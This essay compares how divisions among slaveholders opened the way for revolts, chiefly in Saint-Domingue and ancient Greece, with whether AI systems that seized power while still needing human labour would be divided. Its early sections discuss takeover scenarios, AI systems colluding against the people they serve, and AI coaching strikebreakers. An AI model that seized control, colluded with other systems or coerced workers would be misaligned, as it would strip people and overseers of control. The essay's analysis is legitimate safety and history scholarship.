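# Divisions within ruling groups as openings for revolt, and whether AI rulers would be divided

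## Rulers who depend on those they rule, and the question about AI

For much of recorded history, small groups have lived off the labor of people they held by force. Most revolts against these groups failed. The great exception among slave revolts is the rebellion of 1791 to 1803 in the French colony of Saint-Domingue. The encyclopedia article *Slave Rebellions* recounts how it overthrew slavery and led to the independence of Haiti. The colony's masters were fighting one another at the time, and quarrels among masters also helped some other revolts. How much did those quarrels matter, compared with the strength of the rebels?

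AI rule remains hypothetical, but some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems will seize power over people. If they did so while still needing human workers to keep them running, they would be in roughly the same position as slaveholders, who depended on the people they ruled. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will gain great power, but guesses that they will not seek it insatiably.

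In this section, a ruling group means those who together control the means of force over a population and live off its work. A division is open conflict within that group, either war between its members or a struggle over who may give orders. An opening is a period when a division weakens repression or leads one side to seek help from the ruled.

### Why needing workers does not prevent ruling them

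Needing human workers may not prevent an AI system from ruling them. A blog post by AI Impacts, a research group, describes how an AI could depend on people. Data centers draw electricity from a grid, people run the grid's power plants and make the replacement parts, and an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its power. AI Impacts used this only to argue against the idea of an AI that wipes out humanity all at once. The post did not argue that workers whom an AI cannot replace could force it to accept their terms by stopping work.

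But slaveholders could not do without their workers either. In 1757 the Dutch governor of Surinam sent an emissary to make peace with a community of escaped slaves. One of their leaders told him that cruel overseers were driving away the very people "without whose hands your colony must drop to nothing." In *From Rebellion to Revolution*, the historian Eugene Genovese (1979) quotes the speech from Captain Stedman's account. The leader was right that the colony depended on enslaved workers, but slavery in Surinam continued for more than a century after the speech. In North America, slavery lasted about two hundred years.

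Because masters depended on their slaves, they had reason to keep them alive and working, but not to free them, and were more determined to prevent their escape. AI Impacts considers whether an AI might similarly enslave or persuade people with skills it lacked until it had acquired those skills, and argues that this would be hard because those people are numerous and live all over the world. The difficulty is real, but slaveholders overcame a smaller version of it in many colonies.

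Plato offered an explanation of how they managed it. In the *Republic*, rich men with many slaves sleep soundly because "the whole city is leagued together for the protection of each individual." If a god carried one of them off, with his family, property and fifty slaves, to a wilderness where no free men could help him, he would live in fear. He would need his slaves' labor as much as he did in the city, but he would have no other masters within call. If Plato is right, we should look for weakness in a ruling group by examining how willing its members are to help one another.

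Some masters did lose to revolts, so the long life of slavery does not settle the matter. Genovese lists "conflict within the ruling class" as one of eight conditions that favored revolt. Winthrop Jordan's 1980 review of Genovese's book in The New York Review of Books gives the full list, which also includes a large black majority, big plantations, absent owners, famine and terrain that suited fighters on the run. Genovese expressly declined to rank the conditions, so the list supports the claim that division helped but leaves open whether it helped more than the others.

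AI rulers would differ from slaveholders in at least one way that favors the workers. Outside the United States, slave populations in the Americas did not reproduce themselves, and planters made up the losses by buying more captives from Africa. AI rulers of the whole world would have no outside population to draw on. They would have to replace workers with machines, and people disagree about how soon machines could take over the work.

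### What the workers do, and what a strike would cost

AI rulers would depend on human labor for as long as they could not keep power plants, chip factories and data centers running without human workers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, described the end of that period in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. That would take robots to maintain the grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and construct buildings to house the chips. Cotra also thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world, and keep firm control of it, before they became self-sufficient.

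A large data center needs cooling, transformers, substations and backup power, as *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out, and all of these need people to operate them. When a storm brings down a power line, a crew repairs it, and when a server fails, a technician swaps it. The journalist Timothy B. Lee observed in an essay for the newsletter Understanding AI that few robots, if any, had the agility for either job. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* imagines an economy that makes only robots, chips and whatever those require, and estimates that roughly a third of the tasks call for movement and manual dexterity. Half of that manual work is in factories, 32 percent is outdoors, and 18 percent is maintenance and repair. Repair is especially hard to automate because breakdowns follow no routine and often happen in cramped places. If that is right, line crews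 and repair technicians would be among the last people AI rulers could do without.

If the crews and the power plant operators refused to work, faults would accumulate, the backup generators would run out of fuel, and the data center would lose power, shutting down the AI systems in it. But the same lines also feed homes, hospitals and water pumps, and AI rulers who controlled the switches could cut those off first to save the remaining power for themselves. People do not survive long without water, whereas an AI model's files survive on a disk without electricity. The model could not run again, though, until somebody restored the power. The rulers could also punish strikers, but killing or crippling skilled workers would leave fewer people to repair the grid. Each side could hurt the other only by hurting itself, so the result would depend on which could hold out longer.

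Some workers would have more leverage than others. A strike at a power plant might affect the rulers within days, but one at a chip factory would take far longer, because the rulers could keep using the chips they already had. AI Impacts estimates that the processors that run AI models last about five to seven years.

The power of workers to resist also depends on how many of them the rulers need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that the AI systems of the day need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Lee stresses that this work is widely spread, since a resource that comes from a mine in Chile requires somebody at that mine. A ruling group that needs tens of millions of workers needs the compliance of whole populations. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra notes, a few coerced people or willing defectors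 could be enough. A general refusal to work would then lose most of its force, because the rulers could do without everyone else.

AI might also weaken a strike by telling untrained replacements how to do the work. Cotra and Lee discuss a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Luisa Rodriguez, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, describes AI systems coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. A lineman's bargaining power comes partly from knowing things that other people don't. If any able-bodied person with an earpiece could do the job, the rulers could replace strikers with whoever was hungriest. Lee doubts that people would put up with such an arrangement and hopes they wouldn't, but the history of slavery gives little support for that hope.

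No one knows how long AI systems would depend on people, and estimates differ widely. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10 percent even within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* leans toward a short period. It expects the necessary machines to be within reach once AI can do all remote work, and an earlier part of the series found that building them at scale would take only a few years. Bales raises the possibility that there would be no such period, because any system able to take control might already be able to do without people. AI systems would dominate people for their labor only if their abilities fell in what Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone," strong enough to take control but weak enough to need help. Bales allows, though, that AI systems could be strong in the abilities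 that win power and weak in others. A system that excelled at strategy but lacked good robotic hands would be an example.

Even without a seizure of power, the workers' position would weaken as machines took over their jobs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that replacing human labor step by step reduces people's control over the economy and the state. Any leverage people have from their labor would therefore be greatest early on.

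Rulers can also get people to work without force. Bales points out that nations often trade for what they could try to take, because war harms even the winner, and AI systems might likewise prefer to pay wages. People could still have little say in how such a world was run, but the comparison with slave revolts applies most directly where rulers rely on force.

### Where AI rulers might divide

"The AI" in such scenarios could be one system or a great many. Once a developer (a company or state body that trains AI models) has trained a model, many copies of it can run at once, and each running copy is called an instance. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, such as running a warehouse or managing part of a power grid. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, estimated that the computing power used to train the first AI with human-level skills could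 then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. It is far from obvious whether several hundred million instances of one model would make up one ruler or several hundred million, and Bales remarks that it is unclear how to count AI systems.

Instances of a single model seem the least likely AI rulers to turn against each other, because they share the same training. But they would still have different tasks, instructions and memories. For example, an instance running a power company and another running a chip factory might both need the same repair crew at the same time. Whether such competition could grow into open conflict depends on the goals their training gave them.

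Models from different developers have less in common. The usual worry about AI takeover concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. Two developers could fail in different ways and produce models whose unintended goals clash. Those models would then have a reason for conflict even if both had escaped human control.

Developers also compete for customers, chips and skilled staff. This competition between human organizations would divide AI rulers only if it continued after the takeover, for example because each company's models kept defending that company's data centers. Rivalry between states is more dangerous because states have armies. War between states is the closest parallel to what happened around Saint-Domingue, where the French, British and Spanish each armed or courted the others' slaves. AI systems that had taken over several governments separately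 might inherit those governments' borders, weapons and mutual suspicion.

These lines of division need not coincide. Two hostile states might run their armies on the same model, whose instances could have more in common with one another than with either government. The models of two rival companies might quietly cooperate. Cooperation among AI systems against the wishes of the people they are supposed to serve is called collusion. The extreme case of such unity is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could consist of one AI system or of many that acted as one, and either way it would have no divisions for workers to use.

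Lee argued in replies to readers of Understanding AI that an AI hiring people to build a robot army would have trouble keeping it secret, because some of the workers would become suspicious and report it to the government. If AI rulers had already taken power, workers would have no outside authority to report to, unless the rulers were divided and one of them had a use for the report.

### Three questions, and three views

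Whether dependence on human labor would give people a way out from under AI rule turns on three questions.

Wars between masters may have allowed some slave revolts to succeed, or those revolts may have succeeded anyway because of numbers, terrain and leadership. Which explanation is right affects how much weight the historical comparison deserves, but it cannot by itself show what AI systems would do.

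**Would AI rulers be divided?** To the objection that many companies and governments with AI would balance one another, Karnofsky replies that the outcome depends on the total strength of AI systems against that of people. Karnofsky's argument is conditional on the AI systems coordinating. Bales suggests their cooperation would depend on whether they can do the reasoning that cooperation requires, whether people have anything to offer as allies, and whether AI systems have better means of cooperating with one another than with people.

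People may not be able to use divisions among their rulers, because rulers who hate each other can still agree that nobody should arm the workers. Bales thinks that if AI systems competed with each other, people might ally with some against others. But Bales also notes that the most capable systems might decide what happens to people, and that weaker systems that need labor might get it from other AI systems instead.

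One view is that AI rulers would be divided, as human rulers have been, and that their divisions would give people openings for revolt. Another is that AI systems would reach agreement with one another despite their differences, and people would face a united ruling group. A third is that rivalry among AI rulers might well persist, but people would gain little from it.

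## The Haitian Revolution: what the masters' divisions did

In 1789 Saint-Domingue had about 480,000 enslaved people, 30,000 whites and 28,000 free people of color, according to Jeremy Popkin (2014) in *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)*. The enslaved outnumbered everyone else by about eight to one. David Geggus (1978), in *The British Occupation of Saint Domingue 1793-98*, calls it a neglected paradox that the world's only successful slave revolt broke out in a colony where slaves had resisted comparatively little before. Something must have changed around 1790, and the most visible change was that the French Revolution had set the colony's free people fighting among themselves.

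Planters were already at odds with France. Molly Herrmann (2005) explains in *The French Colonial Question and the Disintegration of White Supremacy* that a governor and an intendant appointed by France ran the colony, and that planters had to trade with France alone. Planters wanted to run their own affairs, and threatened to declare independence or go over to Britain if Paris interfered with slavery. The whites were also divided among themselves. "Patriots" supported the revolution in France and "royalists" opposed it. Geggus notes that poor whites with no stake in the plantations showed little enthusiasm for defending them.

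The quarrel between whites and free people of color was the most dangerous to slavery. Free people of color owned about a third of the colony's slaves, so they had as much reason as any planter to fear a revolt. But the law barred them from voting and public office because of their African descent. They also made up most of the militia that kept the slaves under control, so if they broke with the whites, the colony would lose much of that force.

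### From Ogé's rising to the law of April 1792

In October 1790 Vincent Ogé, a rich free man of color, returned from France and led a small rising for equal rights. He did not seek support among the slaves, and white troops soon crushed the rising. The white militia added a corps of black volunteers, according to Country Studies' *The Slave Rebellion of 1791*. The slaves gained nothing directly from this first fight between slaveholders. But the colonial authorities executed Ogé and his followers so cruelly that the National Assembly in Paris blamed the colonists. In May 1791 the Assembly gave political rights to a minority of free people of color, and the whites began to quarrel with Paris as well.

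On the night of 22 August 1791, slaves across the northern plain rose together, burning plantations and killing masters. Macmillan's *The Outbreak of Revolt* cites an observer who put their strength within a week at 10,000, with 700 or 800 on horseback. The digital encyclopedia EHNE attributes the speed of the revolt mainly to the masters' lack of cohesion. Patriots and royalists accused each other of arming the slaves, and some royalists tried to use the revolt as proof that the colony needed firm control. Some priests, free people of color and adventurers who expected to profit from disorder helped the rebels. At the same time, free people of color in the west began their own rebellion, so the whites had to fight two wars. They had about 2,000 soldiers, the same number as Jamaica, which had half as many slaves and where a feared rising never came.

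The rebels' own organization mattered too. Their leaders were mostly coachmen, foremen and craftsmen, whose work took them among whites and let them follow white politics. They had planned the rising at a series of night meetings.

Though divided, the whites agreed not to bargain. Late in 1791 Jean-François, the leading rebel commander, offered to persuade his followers to go back to work. In return he asked for an amnesty, freedom for 50 leaders and 400 officers, and an end to whipping and solitary confinement. These were modest terms for ending the largest slave revolt the Americas had seen, but the colonists rejected them.

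In the west and south, the masters' divisions led them to arm slaves. Whites and free people of color were at war there, and each side needed soldiers. Laurent Dubois (2004), in *Avengers of the New World*, describes free men of color occupying plantations to find recruits and sometimes shooting slave drivers who resisted. The town of Les Cayes ordered that one slave in ten be recruited to fight the free men of color. Slaveholders in the Americas had long freed a few slaves in return for military service, and most assumed they could do so again without endangering slavery.

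White radicals in Port-au-Prince formed a "Company of Africans" from the town's slaves, and in March 1792 it helped them take Croix-des-Bouquets, a stronghold of the free people of color. Ten to fifteen thousand plantation slaves then rose under a leader named Hyacinthe and took it back. Thousands of slaves were fighting one another in a war over other people's rights. Afterward, the authorities freed several hundred of the slaves' leaders on condition that they police the plantations. Hyacinthe, one of those freed, helped restart sugar production.

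Events went differently in the south. Armand and Martial, who led bands of armed slaves there, demanded three free days a week for all slaves, freedom for several hundred leaders and an end to whipping. When the authorities refused to negotiate, the two men took their followers into the mountains at Les Platons. The governor sent an army after them and lost 200 white soldiers. The Provincial Assembly then offered freedom to about 700 of the fighters, but only a little more than half accepted, and the rest preferred to rely on their weapons. Dubois, who acknowledges a large debt to the historian Carolyn Fick, emphasizes that slaves gained military experience and new political ideas from the masters' wars. But they could use that experience to defend slavery as well as to attack it. The outcome depended a good deal on whether the authorities could win over their leaders with concessions, and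 on whether the slaves had a safe refuge.

On 4 April 1792 the National Assembly tried to repair the split among the slaveholders by giving full political rights to all free people of color. Its explicit aim was to defeat the slaves. The law is a rough test of how much the division had mattered. If the rebels had survived because of the division, they should have done worse once whites and free people of color were on the same side.

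### How close the revolt came to defeat

They did do worse, though not at once. The law reached the colony in May, and in *The Black Jacobins* the Caribbean writer C. L. R. James quotes officials' letters reporting that whites everywhere had accepted it. In September two commissioners, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Etienne Polverel, arrived from France with 6,000 troops. Sonthonax announced that the colony now had only two classes, free men and slaves, and assured the planters that slavery would stay.

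Then the command split. Desparbès, the new governor-general, had quarreled with the commissioners on the voyage over. The volunteers in their force supported the French Revolution, while the regular soldiers were loyal to the king. In October word came that Parisians had overthrown Louis XVI, and royalists and republicans in the colony turned on each other. Sonthonax won with the help of free men of color and sent Desparbès home. Soon afterward the regiment stationed in Le Cap, the main northern port, refused to accept officers of color, and fighting broke out in the streets.

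Geggus estimates that the French lost at least a month of campaigning to this strife. A month's delay was serious in that climate because, by one account, disease had killed half the troops within two months of their landing.

The offensive finally came in January 1793. General Etienne Laveaux drove the northern rebels out of almost all their mountain camps, and at Milot a unit of free men of color scaled the walls of the fort held by Biassou, another of the main rebel commanders. In the south an expedition captured Les Platons with the help of several hundred slave soldiers under Jean Kina, himself a slave, and massacred the people who had stayed behind. James writes that 15,000 starving men, women and children came begging to return to the plantations. Others fled across the border to the Spanish colony of Santo Domingo. According to Geggus, the Spaniards returned some of them to their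 masters and kept others as slaves.

Most historians who discuss these weeks think the revolt was in serious danger. James describes it as "at its last gasp," and Geggus thinks it came very close to being extinguished. *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, an essay from the French national library (BnF), likewise finds that the rebels seemed likely to lose only when whites and free people of color joined forces. Dubois is more doubtful and calls the French victories "only partial." The rebels often escaped before the French could catch them and built new camps higher up. Several hundred men from one band calmly gathered salt on the coast near the town of Limonade. Many whites shirked military service, and there were never enough free men of color to put down the revolt.

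Dubois shows that the French had not won, which is compatible with Geggus's view that they were winning. Geggus also notes that most slaves in the west and south were still on their plantations, and that many planters in the Artibonite region had returned to theirs and were looking forward to better days. The most likely result of a few more months of united effort was probably a restored plantation system with armed bands surviving in the mountains, as planters in other colonies had lived with for generations.

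James and Geggus disagree about why the French stopped. James says Sonthonax recalled Laveaux to defend the coast because war had broken out with Spain and Britain. On this account, a division among the slaveholding powers saved the revolt at the last minute. Geggus thinks this is unproven. Illness probably forced Laveaux back to Le Cap on 12 February, and local politics and then an order from Sonthonax on 10 March kept him there. The campaign was also losing more than twenty men a day to disease.

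The dates support Geggus on the first point. Britain and France went to war only that February, and the commissioners' crossing had taken about seven weeks, so nobody in Le Cap could have known of the war by the 12th. But Sonthonax could see a war coming, which may well have influenced the order of 10 March. By then he was making overtures to the rebels.

### Rivals bid for black soldiers

Whatever stopped Laveaux, Geggus agrees with James that the war transformed the rebels' position. Spain and Britain both wanted Saint-Domingue but had few soldiers to spare. European troops died quickly in the Caribbean, so any power that hoped to take or keep the colony needed soldiers who already lived there. In February 1793 the French and Spanish governments each told their officials to recruit the black rebels. Sonthonax and Polverel freed slaves who had fought in the civil wars of the west and south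 and formed them into "Legions of Equality," but at first they won over few of the northern rebels.

Spain did better, offering freedom and land to those who would fight the French, and by June Jean-François and Biassou had brought over more than 10,000 men. Only months earlier, Spaniards had been sending rebels back to their masters or enslaving them. Since then Spain had gained an enemy to use the rebels against, while the rebels' own position had not improved and, if anything, had weakened. This is the clearest case in the revolution of a division among masters helping the ruled.

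The French were meanwhile fighting one another again. François-Thomas Galbaud, a new governor who owned property in the colony, reached Le Cap in May 1793 while the commissioners, Sonthonax and Polverel, were away. Planters feared that the commissioners were about to turn the rebels into free soldiers, and urged Galbaud to resist them. The commissioners came back and locked Galbaud up on a ship in the harbor, among sailors who hated the commissioners. On 20 June he led several thousand men ashore, and by the next day they had driven the commissioners to the edge of town.

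Sonthonax and Polverel responded by offering freedom and citizenship to any "black warriors" who would fight for the Republic. A rebel band several thousand strong came down from the hills under an elderly African named Pierrot and defeated Galbaud. Most of Le Cap burned. James puts the number of refugees who sailed away at 10,000, and most never returned. The quarrel among French officials over who was in charge had damaged white rule more in one week than the rebels had in months.

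The offer of 21 June covered only men who would fight, and most rebels stayed with Spain, which was already promising its soldiers as much. Nesbitt, in *Sonthonax's Proclamation*, describes how the commissioners responded by offering freedom to more people. On 11 July they added the soldiers' wives and children. On 29 August Sonthonax freed every slave in the northern province, and by the end of October Polverel had done the same in the west and south. The main rebel leaders still refused to join the commissioners. According to Nesbitt, this was because they knew Paris had not approved the decree and might cancel it.

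Jean-François and Biassou could turn the French down because they could go on drawing supplies from Spain. A slave without another patron usually has to accept when his master offers slightly better terms.

France offered the slaves far more than Spain or Britain did, partly because of Sonthonax's convictions. In 1790 he had predicted that Africans would one day sit in the French assembly, and BnF lists a commissioner's abolitionist past as one of three causes of emancipation, along with the military crisis and the undefeated revolt. But despite his convictions, Sonthonax had promised to uphold slavery when he landed. By the summer of 1793 the planters had deserted the Republic, many of them for Britain, so it had little left to lose by offending them. Spain and Britain wanted those planters' support and could not offer freedom to every slave without losing it.

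On 4 February 1794 the National Convention in Paris heard a delegation from Saint-Domingue and abolished slavery in all French colonies. The deputies cheered, but they were also trying to win a war against Britain. Popkin observes that the decree never took effect in France's two Indian Ocean colonies, which the British were not threatening.

Toussaint Louverture changed sides that May. He was a former slave, freed long before the revolution, who had been fighting for Spain with what was becoming the best-trained force in the colony, and he brought about 4,000 soldiers over to Laveaux. James presents this as a matter of principle, writing that Louverture had offered to join the French a year earlier if they would recognize the liberty of the blacks, and joined them once Paris had done so. Dubois is skeptical about the earlier offer. In his surviving letter, Louverture says only that he had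 proposed "avenues of reconciliation," and an early biographer inserted the words about liberty.

Louverture had other reasons to leave the Spanish side. He had fallen out with Biassou, French planters were returning under Spanish protection, and slaves in parts of the north had revolted when the Spaniards tried to bring back the whip. Dubois thinks word of the decree had probably reached Louverture by May, but Louverture kept in touch with the Spaniards until a printed copy arrived in July, and then he attacked them. The vote in Paris and the French army's improving chances both seem to have mattered a great deal in his decision.

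Even false news could have an effect. In June 1793 Pierrot had heard that France, Spain and England all favored a general emancipation. None of them did at that point, and a few weeks later he joined the French. BnF describes a series of Caribbean revolts and plots, beginning in Martinique in 1789, in which slaves believed that slavery had already ended and their masters were hiding it. Open quarrels among the rulers probably made such stories easier to believe.

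### Promises and how they fared

Each power found it hard to keep the promises it had made to win allies. The British landed in September 1793 with 600 men, hoping that people in the colony would do most of the fighting. Free people of color were now badly split, because the Republic that had made them equal was freeing their slaves. In the port of Saint-Marc, their leaders accepted British rule on the condition that racial equality be kept. The British then applied the discriminatory law of their own colonies, removed men of color from official posts and threatened some with deportation. Many free people of color began to drift back to the French side.

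British officials did no better with black soldiers. James reports that they had orders not to promise freedom to men who served with them, and offered money instead. They tried to win over Dieudonné, who led several thousand fighters near Port-au-Prince, but had to be so guarded in their offers that he grew suspicious. Louverture sent envoys with a letter warning that the British meant to restore slavery. When the envoys read it aloud, Dieudonné's men turned on him, and 3,000 joined Louverture.

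Spain tried to keep both its black soldiers and the exiled French planters as allies, but this alliance was unlikely to last because the planters wanted their slaves back. In July 1794, after Louverture defeated him, Jean-François had his troops kill about 700 French planters at Fort-Dauphin while a Spanish garrison looked on.

The French kept more of their promises, but not all of them. In August 1793 Polverel promised soldiers and plantation workers shares of confiscated land after the war, but he left this promise out of his later regulations. The freed people received wages or a share of the crop, and had to stay on the plantations. In his rules, Sonthonax threatened to imprison men who left the estates, unless they were soldiers or property owners, and any woman found wandering. Once Louverture governed the colony himself, he also made people work on the plantations because he needed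 the income for his army.

Rivalry therefore brought good offers, but it did not ensure that anyone would honor them once the need had passed. The freed people were safest while the French needed them as soldiers, as became clear in 1802, when that need disappeared.

### Peace, and Leclerc's army

By 1798 Louverture had negotiated the departure of the British, and by 1801 he was running Saint-Domingue almost as a separate state. Napoleon Bonaparte, now in charge of France, wanted it back, but the British navy kept French ships from crossing the Atlantic. In late 1801 Britain and France made peace, and Napoleon at once prepared an expedition, which landed under General Charles Leclerc early in 1802.

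The former slaves were in trouble within months of the end of divisions among the slaveholding powers, which suggests that those divisions had protected them. The French occupied the main ports. Louverture's leading generals, among them Jean-Jacques Dessalines, went over to Leclerc, and in May Louverture stopped fighting. In June the French arrested him and sent him to France, where he died in prison the next year. Although the freed people had an experienced army and had governed themselves for years, they could not keep out a European power that was at peace with its rivals.

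But the French lost what they had won. Much of the population had never submitted, even when the generals did. By the fall of 1802 the French had restored slavery in Guadeloupe with great bloodshed, and people could see that the same would happen to them. Guerrilla fighting spread, and yellow fever killed Leclerc and more of his soldiers than the rebels did. Dessalines and the other generals changed sides again. War with Britain resumed only in May 1803, cutting the French off from supplies and reinforcements. The French surrendered before the end of the year, and Dessalines declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

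The rising of 1802 spread and the French army wasted away while Britain and France were still at peace, so a new division between the powers cannot explain why the French began to lose. Their later return to war helps explain why Napoleon could not reverse the losses by sending another army.

Earlier divisions had also shaped the people who fought Leclerc, though the opening those divisions created had closed years before. Many had spent years as soldiers for Spain or France. Outside the districts that the British held, everyone had lived without slavery since 1793 or 1794, so they knew what they stood to lose.

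People in Guadeloupe had been free since 1794 and had fought for France, but they still lost, so fighting experience and the memory of freedom were not enough on their own. In Martinique, which the British had held, slavery had never ended. Enfilade's *The First Emancipation* (2026), a notice of a new book by Popkin, dates the final end of slavery in the French colonies where Napoleon had reestablished it to 1848. The most obvious difference in Saint-Domingue was the size of its enslaved population. On Popkin's figures, Martinique and Guadeloupe together had only about 220,000 slaves in 1789, less than half as many as Saint-Domingue. A larger population could hold out longer while fever weakened the French.

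### Divisions against other explanations

Historians who emphasize the rebels' own role have good evidence. Most of the slaves were African-born, and many had fought in the civil wars of the kingdom of Kongo or in other conflicts before slavers bought them. EHNE describes men who, unknown to their buyers, already knew how to handle firearms and cavalry. Between late 1791 and late 1792, the rebels fortified camps, organized the territory they held and traded plunder for Spanish munitions. But African veterans had been arriving for decades and slaves had long been the majority, so these facts can explain the revolt's strength but not its timing.

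The timing fits the masters' divisions much better. BnF counts about fifteen slave rebellions in the history of the Americas with at least 1,000 enslaved participants, and nearly half of them took place in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793. The collapse of order among the whites very likely contributed to this cluster. But slave imports were also at their peak in those years, and news of the antislavery movements in England and France was raising hopes.

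But most of those large revolts in Saint-Domingue lasted only days, weeks or months, and only the one on the northern plain held out until emancipation. They all took place under the same quarreling masters, so the quarrels cannot explain why only that one lasted. It probably lasted partly because it mobilized tens of thousands of people. It also had mountains to retreat to and a border across which it could trade.

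Disease would have killed European soldiers even if their governments had been on good terms. Britain also lost heavily. According to Geggus, in *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, more than 20,000 British soldiers were sent to the colony in the 1790s, and in October 1794 fewer than half of those in Port-au-Prince were fit to fight. But fever took time to weaken an army, and the whites prolonged the armies' exposure to it by fighting one another. Disease also made local soldiers more valuable. French officers had insisted from the start of the revolt that they could not win without men of color who were used to the climate and the terrain. The powers would have had less reason to compete for black troops if their own had stayed healthy.

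The masters' divisions and the rebels' strength are also hard to separate because each added to the other. Spain was recruiting people who, as Dubois puts it, had effectively freed themselves already. It had no use for the unarmed slaves who had wandered across the border that winter. The revolt also widened the split among the masters by pushing Paris to grant equality to free people of color, which enraged many whites. When the commissioners turned to the rebels for help, they drove planters to side with the British.

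James writes that a division in the ruling class "opens the breach," but also that ruling classes keep fighting each other only as long as they do not fear that the masses will seize power. Saint-Domingue is a difficulty for the second claim, because the masters had good reason to fear this by 1793 and still fought each other. Galbaud attacked the commissioners while rebel bands were camped in the hills above the town, and his supporters fought partly because they thought the commissioners were about to free the slaves. Fear of the slaves did unite whites and free people of color for a few months, but it then became a new source of conflict among the masters.

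Popkin gives the divisions more weight than Dubois does. In Popkin's overview, the whites' military superiority let them control the colony until the French Revolution split them and turned free people of color against them. Louverture then succeeded largely by playing the powers off against each other. According to a review, Popkin's *You Are All Free* (2010) rejects two familiar explanations of emancipation, that it was the natural result of French revolutionary ideals and that it was France's response to the slaves' three-year struggle for liberty. The commissioners made their offer of June 1793, which brought Pierrot's band down from the hills, because they were losing a street battle to other Frenchmen.

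The case that the divisions were necessary is strong for 1793 and weaker for 1802. Without the war and the fight over Le Cap, the French would probably have contained the revolt, and general emancipation would have been very unlikely that year. The final victory owed more to popular resistance and yellow fever, although renewed war with Britain helped to secure it. The divisions alone were not enough in either case. Slaves who had no army gained little from the masters' quarrels and risked being killed in them.

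The rebels also had limited time. Geggus thinks a quicker and more determined British intervention might have produced radically different results. In February 1793 most slaves were still on the plantations, many planters were ready to welcome an invader, and the rebels were starving in the mountains. The British didn't land their first 600 men until September, and by then Sonthonax had freed the slaves in the north.

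## Other slave revolts, under divided and united masters

Saint-Domingue's slaves won while their masters were at war with one another. Slaves in many other places revolted and lost, some of them also against divided masters. The Haitian victory is weak evidence about the effects of division unless we compare it with those defeats.

Historians often start from Eugene Genovese's eight conditions, which Vujčić (2023), in *Large Scale Slave Revolts in Ancient Greece*, quotes in full. Genovese thought slaves were more likely to revolt where:

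- owners lived away from their estates, and masters and slaves were strangers to each other's culture
- famine or economic distress struck
- slaves lived in groups of one or two hundred, rather than twenty or so
- the ruling class often split, through war between slaveholding countries or a bitter struggle inside one
- blacks heavily outnumbered whites
- African-born slaves outnumbered those born in the Americas
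- society left room for independent black leaders to emerge
- terrain and politics let runaways form colonies strong enough to threaten the plantations

Genovese offered these as conditions for a revolt to break out, not for it to succeed. Slaves encouraged by a quarrel among their masters could revolt and still lose.

The low country of South Carolina and Georgia met most of the conditions on the list. Slaves there outnumbered whites about nine to one, as Winthrop Jordan pointed out in The New York Review of Books. They worked on large plantations whose owners were often away for months, and many spoke their own language, Gullah. Yet the area had only one major revolt in nearly two hundred years, which Jordan found puzzling. That revolt, at Stono in 1739, came when Spain was offering freedom in Florida to slaves who escaped from the British. Runaways became numerous only after federal troops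 invaded during the Civil War. This gives some support to the idea that division mattered more than most of the other conditions, although the invasion also put a friendly army within reach.

### Helots and slaves in Greece

Paul Cartledge, a historian of Sparta, used Genovese's list to compare two groups of unfree people in ancient Greece. Helots were Greeks who farmed for the Spartans in Laconia and Messenia, and they revolted several times. Most slaves elsewhere in Greece were foreigners their masters had bought, and they hardly ever revolted. Hodkinson, in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy*, thinks the comparison succeeded. Messenia clearly met several of the conditions on the list. The landowners lived across a mountain range in Sparta, the unfree vastly outnumbered the citizens, and the helots shared a language. Slaves at Athens came from many peoples, and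 the historian G. E. M. de Ste. Croix thought this alone made it nearly impossible for them to organize a revolt.

Vujčić is less convinced, because several of the conditions were missing when Greek slaves did revolt. In about 135 BC, news of a slave war in Sicily set off a rising of more than a thousand slaves in Attica, the territory of Athens, and another on the island of Delos. The authorities crushed both quickly. A generation later, slaves from the Attic silver mines killed their guards, seized the stronghold of Sunium and raided the countryside for a long time before they lost. Vujčić finds no famine, no slave majority and no split in the ruling class behind any of these revolts, so they count as failures under united masters.

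Greek slaves took advantage of their masters' wars, usually by running away or joining one side rather than by revolting. More than 20,000 fled from Athens after a Spartan army set up a permanent base in Attica in 413 BC, but a count of revolts would not include them.

The Spartans feared the helots so much that they formally declared war on them every year. When Messenians revolted after an earthquake in the 460s BC, Sparta called in its allies, including Athens. The fighting lasted for years, and the last rebels left their mountain only in return for safe passage out of the country. Athens, which had by then fallen out with Sparta, settled the exiles at Naupactus. In 425 BC, during a long war with Sparta, Athens captured Pylos on the Messenian coast and stationed people from Naupactus there to encourage helots to desert. Four years later the two cities made an alliance. Cartledge (2024),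 in *Sparta*, points out that the Athenians promised in it to help the Spartans if "the slave population" revolted.

Thebes did far more for the helots. It defeated Sparta at Leuctra in 371 BC, and in 370–369 its general Epameinondas invaded Spartan territory and founded an independent Messenian state. Kennell, in *Agreste genus*, calculates that Sparta lost a third of its land and most of its helots. The Messenians are one of the few subject populations to have won lasting freedom, and they did so because a foreign army came. The helots of Laconia rose at the same time, and Kennell thinks they made up most of those who went over to the Thebans. Many other helots volunteered to fight for Sparta, which had promised freedom to those who did. But Laconia's helots remained under Sparta for centuries. Thebes wanted a hostile state on Sparta's western border, and the Messenians could provide one.

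### Revolts that outlasted a division

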